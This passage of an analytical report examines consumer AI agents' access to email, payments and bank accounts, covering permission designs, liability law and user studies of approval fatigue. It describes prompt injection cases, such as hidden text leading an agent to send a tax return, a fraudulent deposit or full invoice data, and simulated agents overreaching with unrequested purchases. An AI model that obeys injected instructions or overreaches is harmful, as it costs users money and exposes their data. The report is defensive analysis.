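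Investors kept funding Instinct despite this. In August, the company announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Meta then released a free competitor. On September 28, about a month after its first announcement, Instinct announced another $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion. Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had co-led the first round, also joined the second.

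The fourfold rise shows that a startup could attract a great deal of money while its users were publicly worried about privacy. It doesn't show that investors were paying for broad access, since they may have been paying for an agent that worked well. One reviewer, Bhatia (2026), called Instinct "extremely good" in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* and couldn't remember being so excited and slightly uncomfortable about an AI product. He used it for a month despite his discomfort, although reviewing products is his job.

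### How Muse decides on an action

Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on September 8, 2026. It placed a second system, called Sentinel, between Muse and the outside world. If a user asks Muse to sell a car, for example, Muse's email to a possible buyer has to pass through Sentinel. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* describe how this works.

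1. The user has already decided what Muse may do with their email. They can let it read messages only, or send them as well. They can also limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time.
2. Muse writes the email and proposes to send it. It can't do so directly, because nothing it does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval.
3. Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. Actions such as sending an email or making a purchase normally go to the user, while lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized go ahead.
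4. If the action requires a password, Muse uses one from secure storage without seeing it. For a purchase, the payment service Link creates a card number that works only once.
5. Muse adds the action to a record that the user can inspect.

Separating Muse from Sentinel helps protect against prompt injection. If a buyer's message contains a hidden instruction to send them the user's tax return, Muse may follow it, but Sentinel can still block it. The protection is weaker when the harmful action resembles something the user has authorized. For example, a user might let Muse answer all buyers without asking, and a hidden instruction might tell it to accept a low offer. Sentinel would then have to judge whether the offer is too low, which is harder than recognizing a tax return.

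Meta didn't require approval for everything. Its executives told Axios that doing so could cause approval fatigue and make the agent less safe, much as Anthropic had argued about its coding agent. Some evidence supports this argument, but it also suits Meta, because its product is more attractive when it interrupts less. Meta's choice of when to ask for approval doesn't show whether safety or the product's appeal mattered more.

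Sentinel doesn't limit Meta's own use of the data. By default, Meta can train its models on what people ask Muse, but users can turn this off. Meta keeps Muse conversations out of its advertising systems. It also promised a confidential version by the end of 2026, in which only the user would hold the key to the data, so Meta couldn't read it.

Fried reports that Muse topped the download charts in its early days. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. Setting up an account is free and takes little commitment, so this number doesn't measure how many people connected their email or let Muse spend money.

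### What OpenAI relaxed between 2025 and 2026

OpenAI introduced dots at its annual developer event on September 29, 2026, fourteen months after Altman's advice. A dot keeps working between conversations and contacts the user when it needs a decision. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) lists changing a password, permanently deleting data and installing software among the actions a dot must ask about. Users can add their own rules.

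Several of the restrictions from July 2025 had loosened by then or did so soon afterward.

| Restriction | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | ChatGPT and dots, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user confirmed consequential actions and watched while it sent email | For some apps, the user can allow all supported actions in advance |
| Memory | Off | Dots remember past conversations and learn preferences |
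| Working time | Worked on tasks the user started or scheduled | Dots work continuously and can take the initiative |
| Purchases | The user confirmed each one | The user still confirms each one, but can store a card |
| Bank accounts | Refused to transfer money | ChatGPT can read linked accounts but can't move money |

Altman's example of a risky task, handling the overnight inbox, is now close to a dot's ordinary work. Users can still follow his advice and grant narrow access, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) tells them to connect the apps a dot needs and to define what it can do on its own.

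OpenAI also kept some restrictions on its widest setting, "Allow all actions." According to its page on app permissions, the standard menu for a whole account doesn't include that setting, though a user may be able to choose it for an individual app. People whose employer manages their workspace can't give these apps a lasting "Always allow." So a person at home, with no security department to consult, can grant more access than an employee can. Employers, unlike most consumers, have the expertise to demand stricter terms and the power to refuse a product.

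OpenAI began letting dots spend money, but only with the user's approval for each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began offering to Pro subscribers in the United States on November 13, stores a card for a dot to use. According to OpenAI's release notes for November 2026, the user reviews the seller, the items, the total and the card, and then authorizes the purchase with their face or fingerprint before the dot pays.

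Safer technology could justify some of these changes, because an agent that better resists prompt injection can have more access at the same risk. But some attacks on OpenAI's model still succeeded in the July 2026 test of coding agents, though dots run on later models.

### Competing on trust

Meta promoted Muse for its privacy and security protections, which it claimed "no other agent provides," rather than for having the most access. It repeatedly told people that they would decide what the agent could reach. SecurityWeek's headline, *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*, reflects that message. SiliconANGLE also judged that Meta was trying to set Muse apart mainly through these features, though it called the product only "sort of" secure by design.

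Meta had particular reasons to promise better protection. The consumer technology site Techlicious reminded readers of Meta's record on privacy, which it said Meta would want them to set aside. A company with a poor reputation has to reassure people before they will connect an inbox. Meta also entered the market within weeks of the complaints about Instinct, when such a promise was likely to attract attention.

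Meta advertises the things Muse can't see, which is evidence that companies aren't simply racing for access. If users chose only the agent that could do the most, Meta would gain little from this advertising. But gaining users' trust can also help a company get more access. Meta announced that Muse would soon support 1Password, a password manager, so that it could use logins people already have. Hiding the passwords from the agent makes this safer, and also makes it easier to persuade someone to connect dozens of accounts at once.

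A user who connects more accounts because new protections have made the agent safer is still within their risk tolerance, but one who does so because of a reassuring advertisement may not be. Most users can't tell these cases apart on their own. They can see that Link has issued a single-use card number, but they can't check that Sentinel is properly separated from Muse. As in the market for lemons, companies can then profit from appearing safe even if their protections don't work.

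### Staged releases and companies that held back

Several companies gave up speed or reach to be cautious. Microsoft's agent features for Windows stayed off until an administrator turned them on. In January 2026, Google let its Gemini assistant use people's Gmail, photos and search history, but only if they opted in. ChatGPT's finance feature has been able to read bank accounts since May 2026, but it could not move money at launch, Quartz (2026) reported.

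OpenAI first released dots to subscribers who paid at least $100 a month and left Enterprise access off by default. It added dots to its $20 plan nine weeks later, on December 2. The company told reporters that early users had helped make dots more reliable, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Anthropic took only four days in January to extend Claude Cowork from its $100 plan to its $20 plan.

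Companies can stage a release for reasons other than safety. OpenAI described dots as "compute-heavy," and the head of its consumer business said in November that a wider release depended on making them cheaper to run. OpenAI also left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom at first, and Forlini suggested that strict privacy laws could be the reason.

OpenAI's decision to delay another product is harder to explain by cost. Less than a day before it introduced dots, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, TechSpot reported. Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was therefore willing to hold back a model despite strong commercial reasons to show its best one, but was unwilling, or saw no need, to hold back the agent.

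Apple's restraint is weaker evidence of a company choosing to ask for less access. Apple had promised a Siri that could draw on personal information and act in apps, but postponed it in March 2025 because the work was taking longer than expected.

### Whether rivals caused the changes

Reporters linked dots to Muse from the start. Fried called dots "an answer to Meta's Muse," and Forlini treated the two as competitors in both articles. Altman himself told the audience that AI assistants in films inspired dots.

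The two launches were three weeks apart, which is too little time to build such an agent but enough to move up a date or change a feature. OpenAI had also wanted broad access before Muse launched. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) reports that on July 9 the company launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers information across apps and files. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's main products, had spoken to the Financial Times about a personal agent that could help "across everything in your life." OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to choose September 29, because it had frozen most major launches for two weeks so that it could release more than 20 products at its annual event.

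OpenAI's later changes to Dots look more like a response to Muse, which had launched with WhatsApp messaging, a way to pay and a free tier. Dots gained text messaging on October 28, the wallet on November 13 and the $20 price on December 2. These changes narrowed all three gaps within three months of Muse's launch, and the wallet clearly widened Dots' access.

Yet each change also has an explanation that doesn't involve Meta. An assistant that books hotels needs some way to pay for them. OpenAI attributed the lower price to more efficient models, and it put the cost of GPT-6.2 Sol at about one-seventh of GPT-6 Astra's on harder everyday tasks. It had also often released features to its highest-paying subscribers first. A lower price brings in more users without requiring any of them to give more access, so even if OpenAI had aimed the cut at Muse, it would have been competing on price rather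 than on access.

Another pair of announcements shows that the order of events can mislead. On September 29, Meta announced that Muse could connect to a range of tools for small businesses, hours before OpenAI introduced dots. If Meta had announced this a day later, it would have looked like a reply to OpenAI's move into office work.

The companies may also have been responding to the same improvements in models, which made agents more dependable for everyone at about the same time. When Meta updated the model behind Muse on September 2, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the improvements would help with personal agents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major model announcements that week. Companies with similar models and tasks would ask for similar access even if they ignored one another. By October,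 Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, described both agents as able to reach emails, logins and calendar events.

When executives mention competitors, they talk about the quality of their models. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'Well, that's true, but'* that in December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered a comparison with the free Muse by saying that dots run on "a much more powerful model." Wang called Meta's model "very competitive" with the best ones. Neither gave a rival's access as a reason to widen their own company's. Executives have little to gain from admitting this motive in public, so their silence is only weak evidence against it, but the claim that competition drives broader access still lacks a direct admission to support it.

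Companies would have reasons to want access even if they had no rivals. Muse carries no advertising, and Wang told Axios that Meta was looking at commerce as another source of revenue. An agent that can buy things is worth more to a commerce business than one that can only recommend them. Instinct and Meta both train on users' data by default, so broader access may give them more training data. A monopolist might ask for the same access with less risk of losing customers.

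The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that competition pushes companies to give agents broad access. Companies compete to offer agents that do more, and doing more has generally required more access. OpenClaw, Instinct, Muse and dots all have access to more of a person's life than ChatGPT agent was meant to have in July 2025. The large companies connected more accounts without copying OpenClaw's lack of limits. They still required approval for the actions they considered most dangerous, and Meta centered its marketing on its safeguards.

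Stronger evidence would come from a change that a company can't easily explain by better safety, lower costs or its own plans. Removing the fingerprint or face check in ChatGPT Wallet could be such a change. If OpenAI did this a few weeks after a rival let its agent make purchases without asking, and fraud and mistaken orders had not fallen, competition would be the most likely reason. Internal documents about the rival's setting would strengthen the case.

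## Access to bank accounts, cards and brokerages

The fingerprint or face check in ChatGPT Wallet protects only one of the ways an agent can reach a person's money. An agent can also read a bank account through a data company, pay with a single-use card number, sign in with the customer's bank password, or trade stocks. A mistake or an attack could cost far more through some of these connections than through others, and the law is often unclear about who would pay.

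### How each connection works

A read-only link lets an agent see an account without changing it. ChatGPT's finance feature uses Plaid, a company that passes data between banks and apps. The user signs in to the bank through Plaid and picks the accounts to share, and ChatGPT receives their balances, transactions, investments and debts. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can't see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. If the user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but financial details in past conversations stay until the user deletes them.

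The company that links an agent to a bank account may have more access to the account than the agent does. The payments company Stripe offers a similar link, and under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), Stripe and its data suppliers may in some cases store the customer's bank username and password and sign in with them.

A single-use virtual card lets an agent pay without seeing the customer's real card. Muse and Instinct both pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the steps for a purchase from an ordinary online shop.

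1. The agent sends Link a spend request, which names the seller and the amount and explains the purchase in at least 100 characters.
2. The customer has 30 minutes to approve or refuse it.
3. Link gives the agent a card number for that purchase only.
4. The agent pays. If shipping or tax raises the price above the approved amount, the agent has to ask again.

Stripe's *Link agent wallet FAQ* warns that customers approve only the amount an agent spends, and that they are responsible even if it buys a different product from the one it showed them. Someone who approves $90 for running shoes could end up with the wrong shoes and still be responsible for the charge.

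A stored card can be charged repeatedly, so without a check like ChatGPT Wallet's, only the card's credit limit would cap the loss. Robinhood is a stock-trading app that also offers a credit card. Its *Agentic Credit Card* explains that the agent gets a separate virtual card and cannot see the rest of the customer's account. Customers can approve every purchase or turn approvals off, but they must set a monthly limit if they turn them off.

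An agent with a stored bank login signs in as the customer. Because a password can't be limited to certain actions, such as checking a balance, the agent can do whatever the bank's website allows, including emptying the account, unless the bank asks for a further code. Instinct accepts users' passwords, much as budgeting apps did long before agents existed.

Robinhood also lets agents trade, but only with the money in a separate account that the customer opens. It notifies the customer of each trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time, but the agent can place orders without the customer approving each one (Robinhood, 2026).

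### What one household could lose

Suppose a customer has $4,000 in checking and $16,000 in savings at one bank, a credit card with a $5,000 limit, and $1,000 in a separate trading account. The table shows the most the customer could lose directly, before any refund, if the agent made the worst possible mistake or an attacker took control of it. The last column is based on an assumed 1% chance each month of losing that whole amount.

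| Connection | Largest direct loss | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only link | $0 | $0 |
| Single-use card for $200 | $200 per approved purchase | $2 with one purchase a month |
| Card with a $200 monthly limit and no approvals | $200 a month | $2 |
| Trading account | $1,000 | $10 |
| Stored credit card with no check | $5,000 | $50 |
| Login that can transfer money | $20,000 | $200 |

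The bank's daily transfer limit might reduce the last figure, and an overdraft might increase it. The zero for the read-only link excludes indirect losses. A thief with the transaction history would know who employs the customer, where they bank and when they pay rent, and could use those details to make a scam call convincing.

The collective trap in the worked example required an expected loss between $20 and $80 a month, so by these figures it could arise only with the unchecked credit card, at $50. The expected loss from the $200 card is well below that range, and users would grant access to it even without rivals. The expected loss from the login is above the range, so they would refuse it even under pressure.

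A customer with $4,000 in the bank would face an expected loss of $40 from the login, which is within the range. Competition could therefore push people with small balances into granting the most dangerous kind of access, although losing $4,000 might hurt them more than losing $20,000 would hurt someone else. In reality, the chance of a loss differs between connections, and nobody knows it well.

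### From refusing transfers to placing trades

ChatGPT agent refused to make bank transfers in July 2025. Ten months later, OpenAI's finance feature could read accounts at more than 12,000 institutions but still couldn't move money. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* reports that Perplexity added bank account links through Plaid on May 14, 2026, one day before OpenAI did. That is too little time for either company to have copied the other. OpenAI had also acquired two finance startups by then, one about seven months earlier, so it was already interested in people's finances.

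OpenAI first offered the feature to Pro subscribers and extended it to the Plus plan in June. OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, now lists free users as well. The feature still can't pay bills, make trades or change account settings. But the same page points to separate plugins from other companies, some of which can carry out trades. A ChatGPT user can therefore gain the ability to trade by adding a plugin, without OpenAI relaxing the limits on its own feature. OpenAI's launch announcement also described a future in which users could get a credit card recommendation and apply for the card inside ChatGPT.

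Robinhood began allowing agents to trade and make purchases on May 27, twelve days after OpenAI's launch. Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reports that agents could trade only stocks at first, with options, cryptocurrency and futures to follow. Those additions could weaken the protection that a separate account provides, because some options strategies can lose more than the customer invested.

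Robinhood comes closer than Meta or OpenAI to competing openly on access. It announced that customers could give agents direct access "without the workarounds or unofficial APIs holding you back elsewhere." (An API is a channel through which one program uses another.) Its sales page for the *Agentic Credit Card* also appeals to competition between users, offering to "book impossible reservations" by taking a table the moment it becomes free. The launch announcement suggests using the card to buy coveted sneakers, though its other examples include dog toys and cake ingredients, which buyers don't have to compete for.

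Earlier in 2026, Dan Hill, a product manager at Stripe, introduced Link's wallet for agents as a way to request money for a purchase. By October 20, Stripe's terms also covered agents that read the customer's financial accounts. If the agent runs on the customer's own device, one authorization can last up to a year.

In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill also announced plans to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could buy without further approval. Link still requires approval for every purchase, according to its help page. Stripe announced the plan before Muse launched, so the plan can't have been a response to Muse.

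### Few figures on spending through agents

There is more public data on interest in agents than on how much money people let them spend. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a Consumer Bankers Association paper, concluded that it was too early to tell whether shoppers had used the agent payment tools launched before the 2025 holidays.

*What Link data tells us about AI spending* (Hill) reports a Stripe survey of 394 Link customers, in which 80% had used a chat-based agent in the past month and half used AI for shopping research at least monthly. Stripe also analyzed payments by 250 million customers and found that they were spending more on AI products than three months before. These are the company's own figures, and the payment data cover people buying AI subscriptions and tools. They don't count purchases made by agents, although Stripe is well placed to measure those.

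OpenAI's figure of more than 200 million people asking ChatGPT about money each month is also self-reported, and people can ask about a budget without giving access to an account. Stripe counts more than 300 million Link users worldwide, but most of them may check out by hand. None of these numbers measures whether users let agents spend more than they intended.

### Who pays under US law

In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E protects people when money leaves their bank account electronically without their permission. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out the limits. A customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. Reporting it later can raise this to $500. If the customer still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sent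 a statement showing it, they can be liable for everything the thief takes from then on. Neither carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, nor a contract with the bank can raise these limits.

But this protection covers only unauthorized transfers. The legal definition on eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, excludes transfers by "a person who was furnished the access device" by the customer. An access device is a card, code or other means of reaching the account. The official commentary, reprinted in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, applies the exclusion to people such as family members. If a woman lends her brother a debit card for groceries and he also buys a television, she bears the loss. The exclusion ends when the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

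The Consumer Bankers Association concludes that customers may be liable for their AI agents' mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight. But a computer program isn't obviously a "person" in the legal sense, and participants at the association's 2025 symposium debated whether the ordinary law on agents applies to software. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that banks may be unwittingly insuring their customers against agents' errors.

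Prompt injection makes liability harder to determine. Suppose hidden text in an apartment listing causes an agent to send a $3,000 deposit to a fraudster. If the law treats the agent as the sender, the customer could lose the full $3,000, because they gave the agent access. If the law treats the fraudster as the sender, the customer would lose at most $50, provided they reported the transfer promptly, because they never gave the fraudster access.

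The exclusion doesn't apply to someone who obtained the card or code by fraud, but this fraudster never obtained either and only steered a program that had them. The bank has to prove that the customer authorized the transfer, but that may not help the customer much, because the bank's records would show a payment by an agent the customer had connected. In *Risks of Robinhood Using AI Agents to Trade, Make Purchases* (Alger, 2026), Justin Fier of the security company Darktrace says that a manipulated agent's activity may look like the user's normal activity.

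For credit cards, a separate rule limits the customer's loss from unauthorized use to $50, but it doesn't protect a customer who gave someone "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best how this applies to agents. The card networks voluntarily waive the $50 too, but that doesn't settle what counts as unauthorized. Disputes over an item that never arrived should be simpler, since they don't depend on who placed the order.

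Companies have tried to use their contracts to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Under Stripe's terms, users who connect an agent to Link authorize whatever it buys, including purchases that result from bugs or misunderstandings, unless Stripe's own technical failure caused them. Robinhood's customers "assume all risk" for their agents' orders. SlashGear reports that the retailer Target also holds buyers responsible for what their agents buy, though it still accepts returns.

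Where Regulation E applies, such terms can't take away its protection, but they may still discourage customers from complaining. Stripe's American customers also have to pursue disputes individually through arbitration. That takes time and perhaps legal fees, so few are likely to pursue a dispute over a $180 jacket.

Competition for customers leads companies to offer some protection. According to The Paypers, Meta promoted Muse as the first agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which include coverage for lost or damaged items and free returns on eligible purchases. A customer could use these protections to return the wrong jacket, but not to recover a deposit sent to a fraudster.

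These contracts leave most of the loss from an agent's errors with the customer, so companies have less reason for caution than the teams in the race model. If the law capped the customer's loss from a stored bank login at $50 and made the bank or agent company pay the rest, the customer's expected loss in the table would fall from $200 to 50 cents a month. Customers would then grant far more access, and the companies would have good reason to make that access safe.

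### How Britain and the EU differ

British and EU law depends more on whether the customer consented to the payment. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank normally has until the end of the next business day to refund a payment the customer didn't consent to. The customer bears at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, but can bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with a password or other security details. American banks can't use negligence to increase the customer's share. A British bank might argue that a customer who typed their bank password into an agent was grossly negligent.

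UK banks have to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. It is unclear whether this rule would cover someone whose agent was tricked instead. In the UK and the EU, companies need a regulator's permission to read customers' accounts or start payments for them, which gives authorities some control over who can offer such access.

For now, the difference is partly theoretical, because Link's wallet for agents is open to people who created their accounts in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore, but not in the UK or the EU.

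### Pressure on banks and card networks

Banks worry that customers will manage their money through an AI company's agent and stop dealing with the bank directly. In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, reports that 57% of bank customers worldwide would consider another company's AI agent if their bank didn't offer one. Hedges also notes that Starbucks, Lowe's and other companies built services inside ChatGPT rather than wait for customers to come to them. Banks could feel similar pressure to give outside agents access to customers' accounts.

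One threat is an agent that moves idle cash to whichever bank pays the most interest. Hedges quotes the banking analyst Tom Brown, who imagines it doing so for a difference of 0.05 to 0.10 percentage points. The household with $20,000 would earn an extra $10 to $20 a year, but would expose its whole balance to an agent that can transfer money. A larger difference might justify moving the money, but a customer could do that once by hand.

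Banks can also compete by protecting customers from agents. Hedges, who now works on giving consumers more control over their data, recommends that banks let customers decide which data each AI company receives and hide identifying details from those companies. The advice fits his cause, but it also gives banks a way to keep customers without granting agents all the access they request. The pizza chain Little Caesars made a similar choice when it joined ChatGPT but kept purchases on its own platform.

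Card networks have moved quickly to keep their role in purchases made by agents. Visa and Mastercard had both launched tools for agent payments by October 2025, according to the Consumer Bankers Association, and Google had announced a payment standard a month earlier. The association expects competition from cheaper systems, including some based on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar). These systems may lack the refunds and dispute rights that card fees help pay for. Banks earn money from those fees, so the association has a reason to stress the danger.

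An agent told to find the lowest price might choose a cheaper payment system without the customer noticing what protection they had lost. Competition between payment systems could therefore increase a customer's risk even if the customer never gave the agent more access.

### Whether spending limits reduce risk

A capped card reduces risk for someone who would otherwise have given the agent a bank login. In the example, that customer's largest direct loss falls from $20,000 to $200. Robinhood's mention of workarounds suggests that some people were already connecting agents to financial accounts in ways the companies hadn't approved. For them, an official connection with a limit could be an improvement.

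A card with a $200 cap increases risk for someone who would otherwise not have let an agent spend anything. But when one customer replaces a login that exposes $20,000 with that card, the total amount exposed falls by $19,800, which offsets the exposure added by 99 new card users. Caps could therefore reduce total losses even if they attracted many new users, but only if enough people gave up riskier forms of access. The new users aren't necessarily exceeding their risk tolerance, since the card is much safer than the login they refused.

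The cap also covers only money. An agent that buys a train ticket with a card capped at $200 may still need access to the user's inbox to find the booking details. If the cap makes people feel safe enough to connect their email, their total exposure could grow even though the agent can't spend much.

Limits that users can change may loosen over time. Link sets a daily maximum that customers can't raise, but Robinhood's customers can change their monthly limit and turn approvals off. Robinhood could test for this by asking new customers the highest limit they would ever accept, then comparing their answers with their settings six months later. If customers in cities where restaurant tables are hard to get raised their limits more than similar customers elsewhere, that would point to competition between users. If limits rose by similar amounts everywhere, growing trust or habit would be a more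 likely explanation.

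## Experiments on how people grant permissions

How much access people grant depends partly on the choices an agent offers them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems researchers had proposed for letting users set an agent's permissions. In May and June 2026, they also tried out five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The commercial agents tended toward two extremes. Either users had to approve one action after another, or an AI model reviewed the actions in a way users could barely see or control.

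ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action its permission settings covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. (OpenAI now allows this for some apps.) ChatGPT's remote-browser agent mode opened Gmail without asking and had no setting to prevent it. Claude sometimes acted without asking even when a tool was set to "Needs approval," for example by creating an email draft. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. Codex users could turn its automatic reviewer on or off only for all tools at once.

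Many of the researchers' proposals reduced the user's effort, based their rules on formal methods, or enforced those rules without relying on an AI's judgment, but none did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. A user who turns on automatic review may therefore just want to avoid the prompts, and may have had no better way to do so.

### Prompts, automatic review and users' own rules

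*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants were Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, as it sorted an inbox, arranged a ride to the airport and finished the trip plans. Eleven actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read the participant's bank transactions.

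Participants in one group approved or refused each action. In another, an AI model approved some actions and left the rest for the participant to decide. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
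|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Seconds spent, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions (94% with approval of each action and 97% with the automatic reviewer). The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, their difference from the group that approved each action remained statistically significant, but their difference from the automatic-review group did not. Their rules also didn't reliably save time.

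The rules offered little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. People who had written "never" for an action weren't asked about it, which may help explain the high approval rate among those who were. But that can't explain why more overreach went ahead in total, about 4.2 actions per person against 2.8 in the group that decided on each action individually.

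The automatic reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the 54% reflects what people refused when asked and doesn't show how well a reviewer would do by itself.

Approval fatigue doesn't explain these differences, because the group that saw the most prompts was the strictest. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

In a questionnaire before Yan's task, participants said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first, or never do them. In the group with its own rules, 56 of the later overreach prompts matched an earlier "never," and participants approved 24 of them (43%). Seventeen of the 35 people approved at least one such prompt. By their own stated limits, these people went past their risk tolerance, and they did so without any rival user or company.

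Some of these people may not have been very attached to their limits. They answered "never" on the questionnaire but then chose "ask" as their rule, while those with firmer views could set the rule to "never" and avoid the prompt. The questionnaire was also vaguer than the prompts. A person could object to "an optional add-on or pass" in general and still find $12 travel insurance reasonable. No real money or messages were at stake, either. Even so, the figure shows how often people may cross a stated limit for ordinary reasons, so researchers who attribute crossings to competition would have to find more of them than in a comparable group without competitive pressure.

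### When an agent asks for data it doesn't need

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied access to data rather than actions. They asked 203 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data. For each piece of data, participants could always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need, much as a travel app might ask for a passport number for a domestic flight.

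When the assistant asked only for necessary data, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74.4% in the questions with unnecessary data. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the agent make mistakes made some people more cautious. But they compared two kinds of question, not the same people before and after a mistake. Participants also had fewer chances to choose "always share" when the data was unnecessary, because there were only five of those questions and 15 of the others. Someone with a 10% chance of choosing it on each question has a 79% chance of choosing it at least once in 15 questions, but only a 41% chance in five.

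The share of people who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%, even though there were fewer questions. That is better evidence that many participants noticed the unnecessary requests and objected to them.

Participants had also picked out the data they thought each task required. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it wasn't. Mistaken beliefs about what was needed therefore seem to account for much of the oversharing, but not all of it.

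Participants also took the type of data into account, choosing "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data, which is consistent with weighing the danger. The researchers had asked about privacy at the start to put participants on their guard, so people may share more freely in everyday use.

### How much the prompt explains

A permission prompt can look harmless because it describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

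The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
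| The same facts, organized around the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Permission prompts with more information cut unsafe approvals by more than half and legitimate ones only slightly. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts, and the added benefit of organizing them was uncertain. The groups differed only in what people could see, so lack of information explains this result better than competitive pressure does.

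But better prompts take longer to read. At these speeds, someone who receives 100 requests a day would spend 27 minutes on the short prompts and 55 minutes on the best ones. A company that explains each action properly could make approval fatigue worse, and its agent would feel slower than a rival's.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists two ways for programmers to avoid constant permission prompts. They can confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated workspace that takes effort to maintain, or use a setting that skips permission checks, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

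Anthropic measured how well 1,053 paid testers caught dangerous commands. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

The drop to about 5% after fifty or more prompts fits approval fatigue. Yet about 83% of testers approved the command early on, before many prompts could have worn them down. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their own work. They were also using a test environment, where a destructive command couldn't harm anything they cared about. And the testers who got past fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue within the session therefore explains at most a small part of the failure to catch these commands.

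Other evidence suggests that fatigue matters more when people choose their settings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents working with files, counted 80 that involved automatic approval. It attributes this choice to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have had to answer. In 31 reports, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. These users had reason to stop reading prompts even without competitive pressure.

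Competition could still contribute indirectly through deadlines. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver. A deadline may come from a rival firm's upcoming release, but it may also be a date a manager picked.

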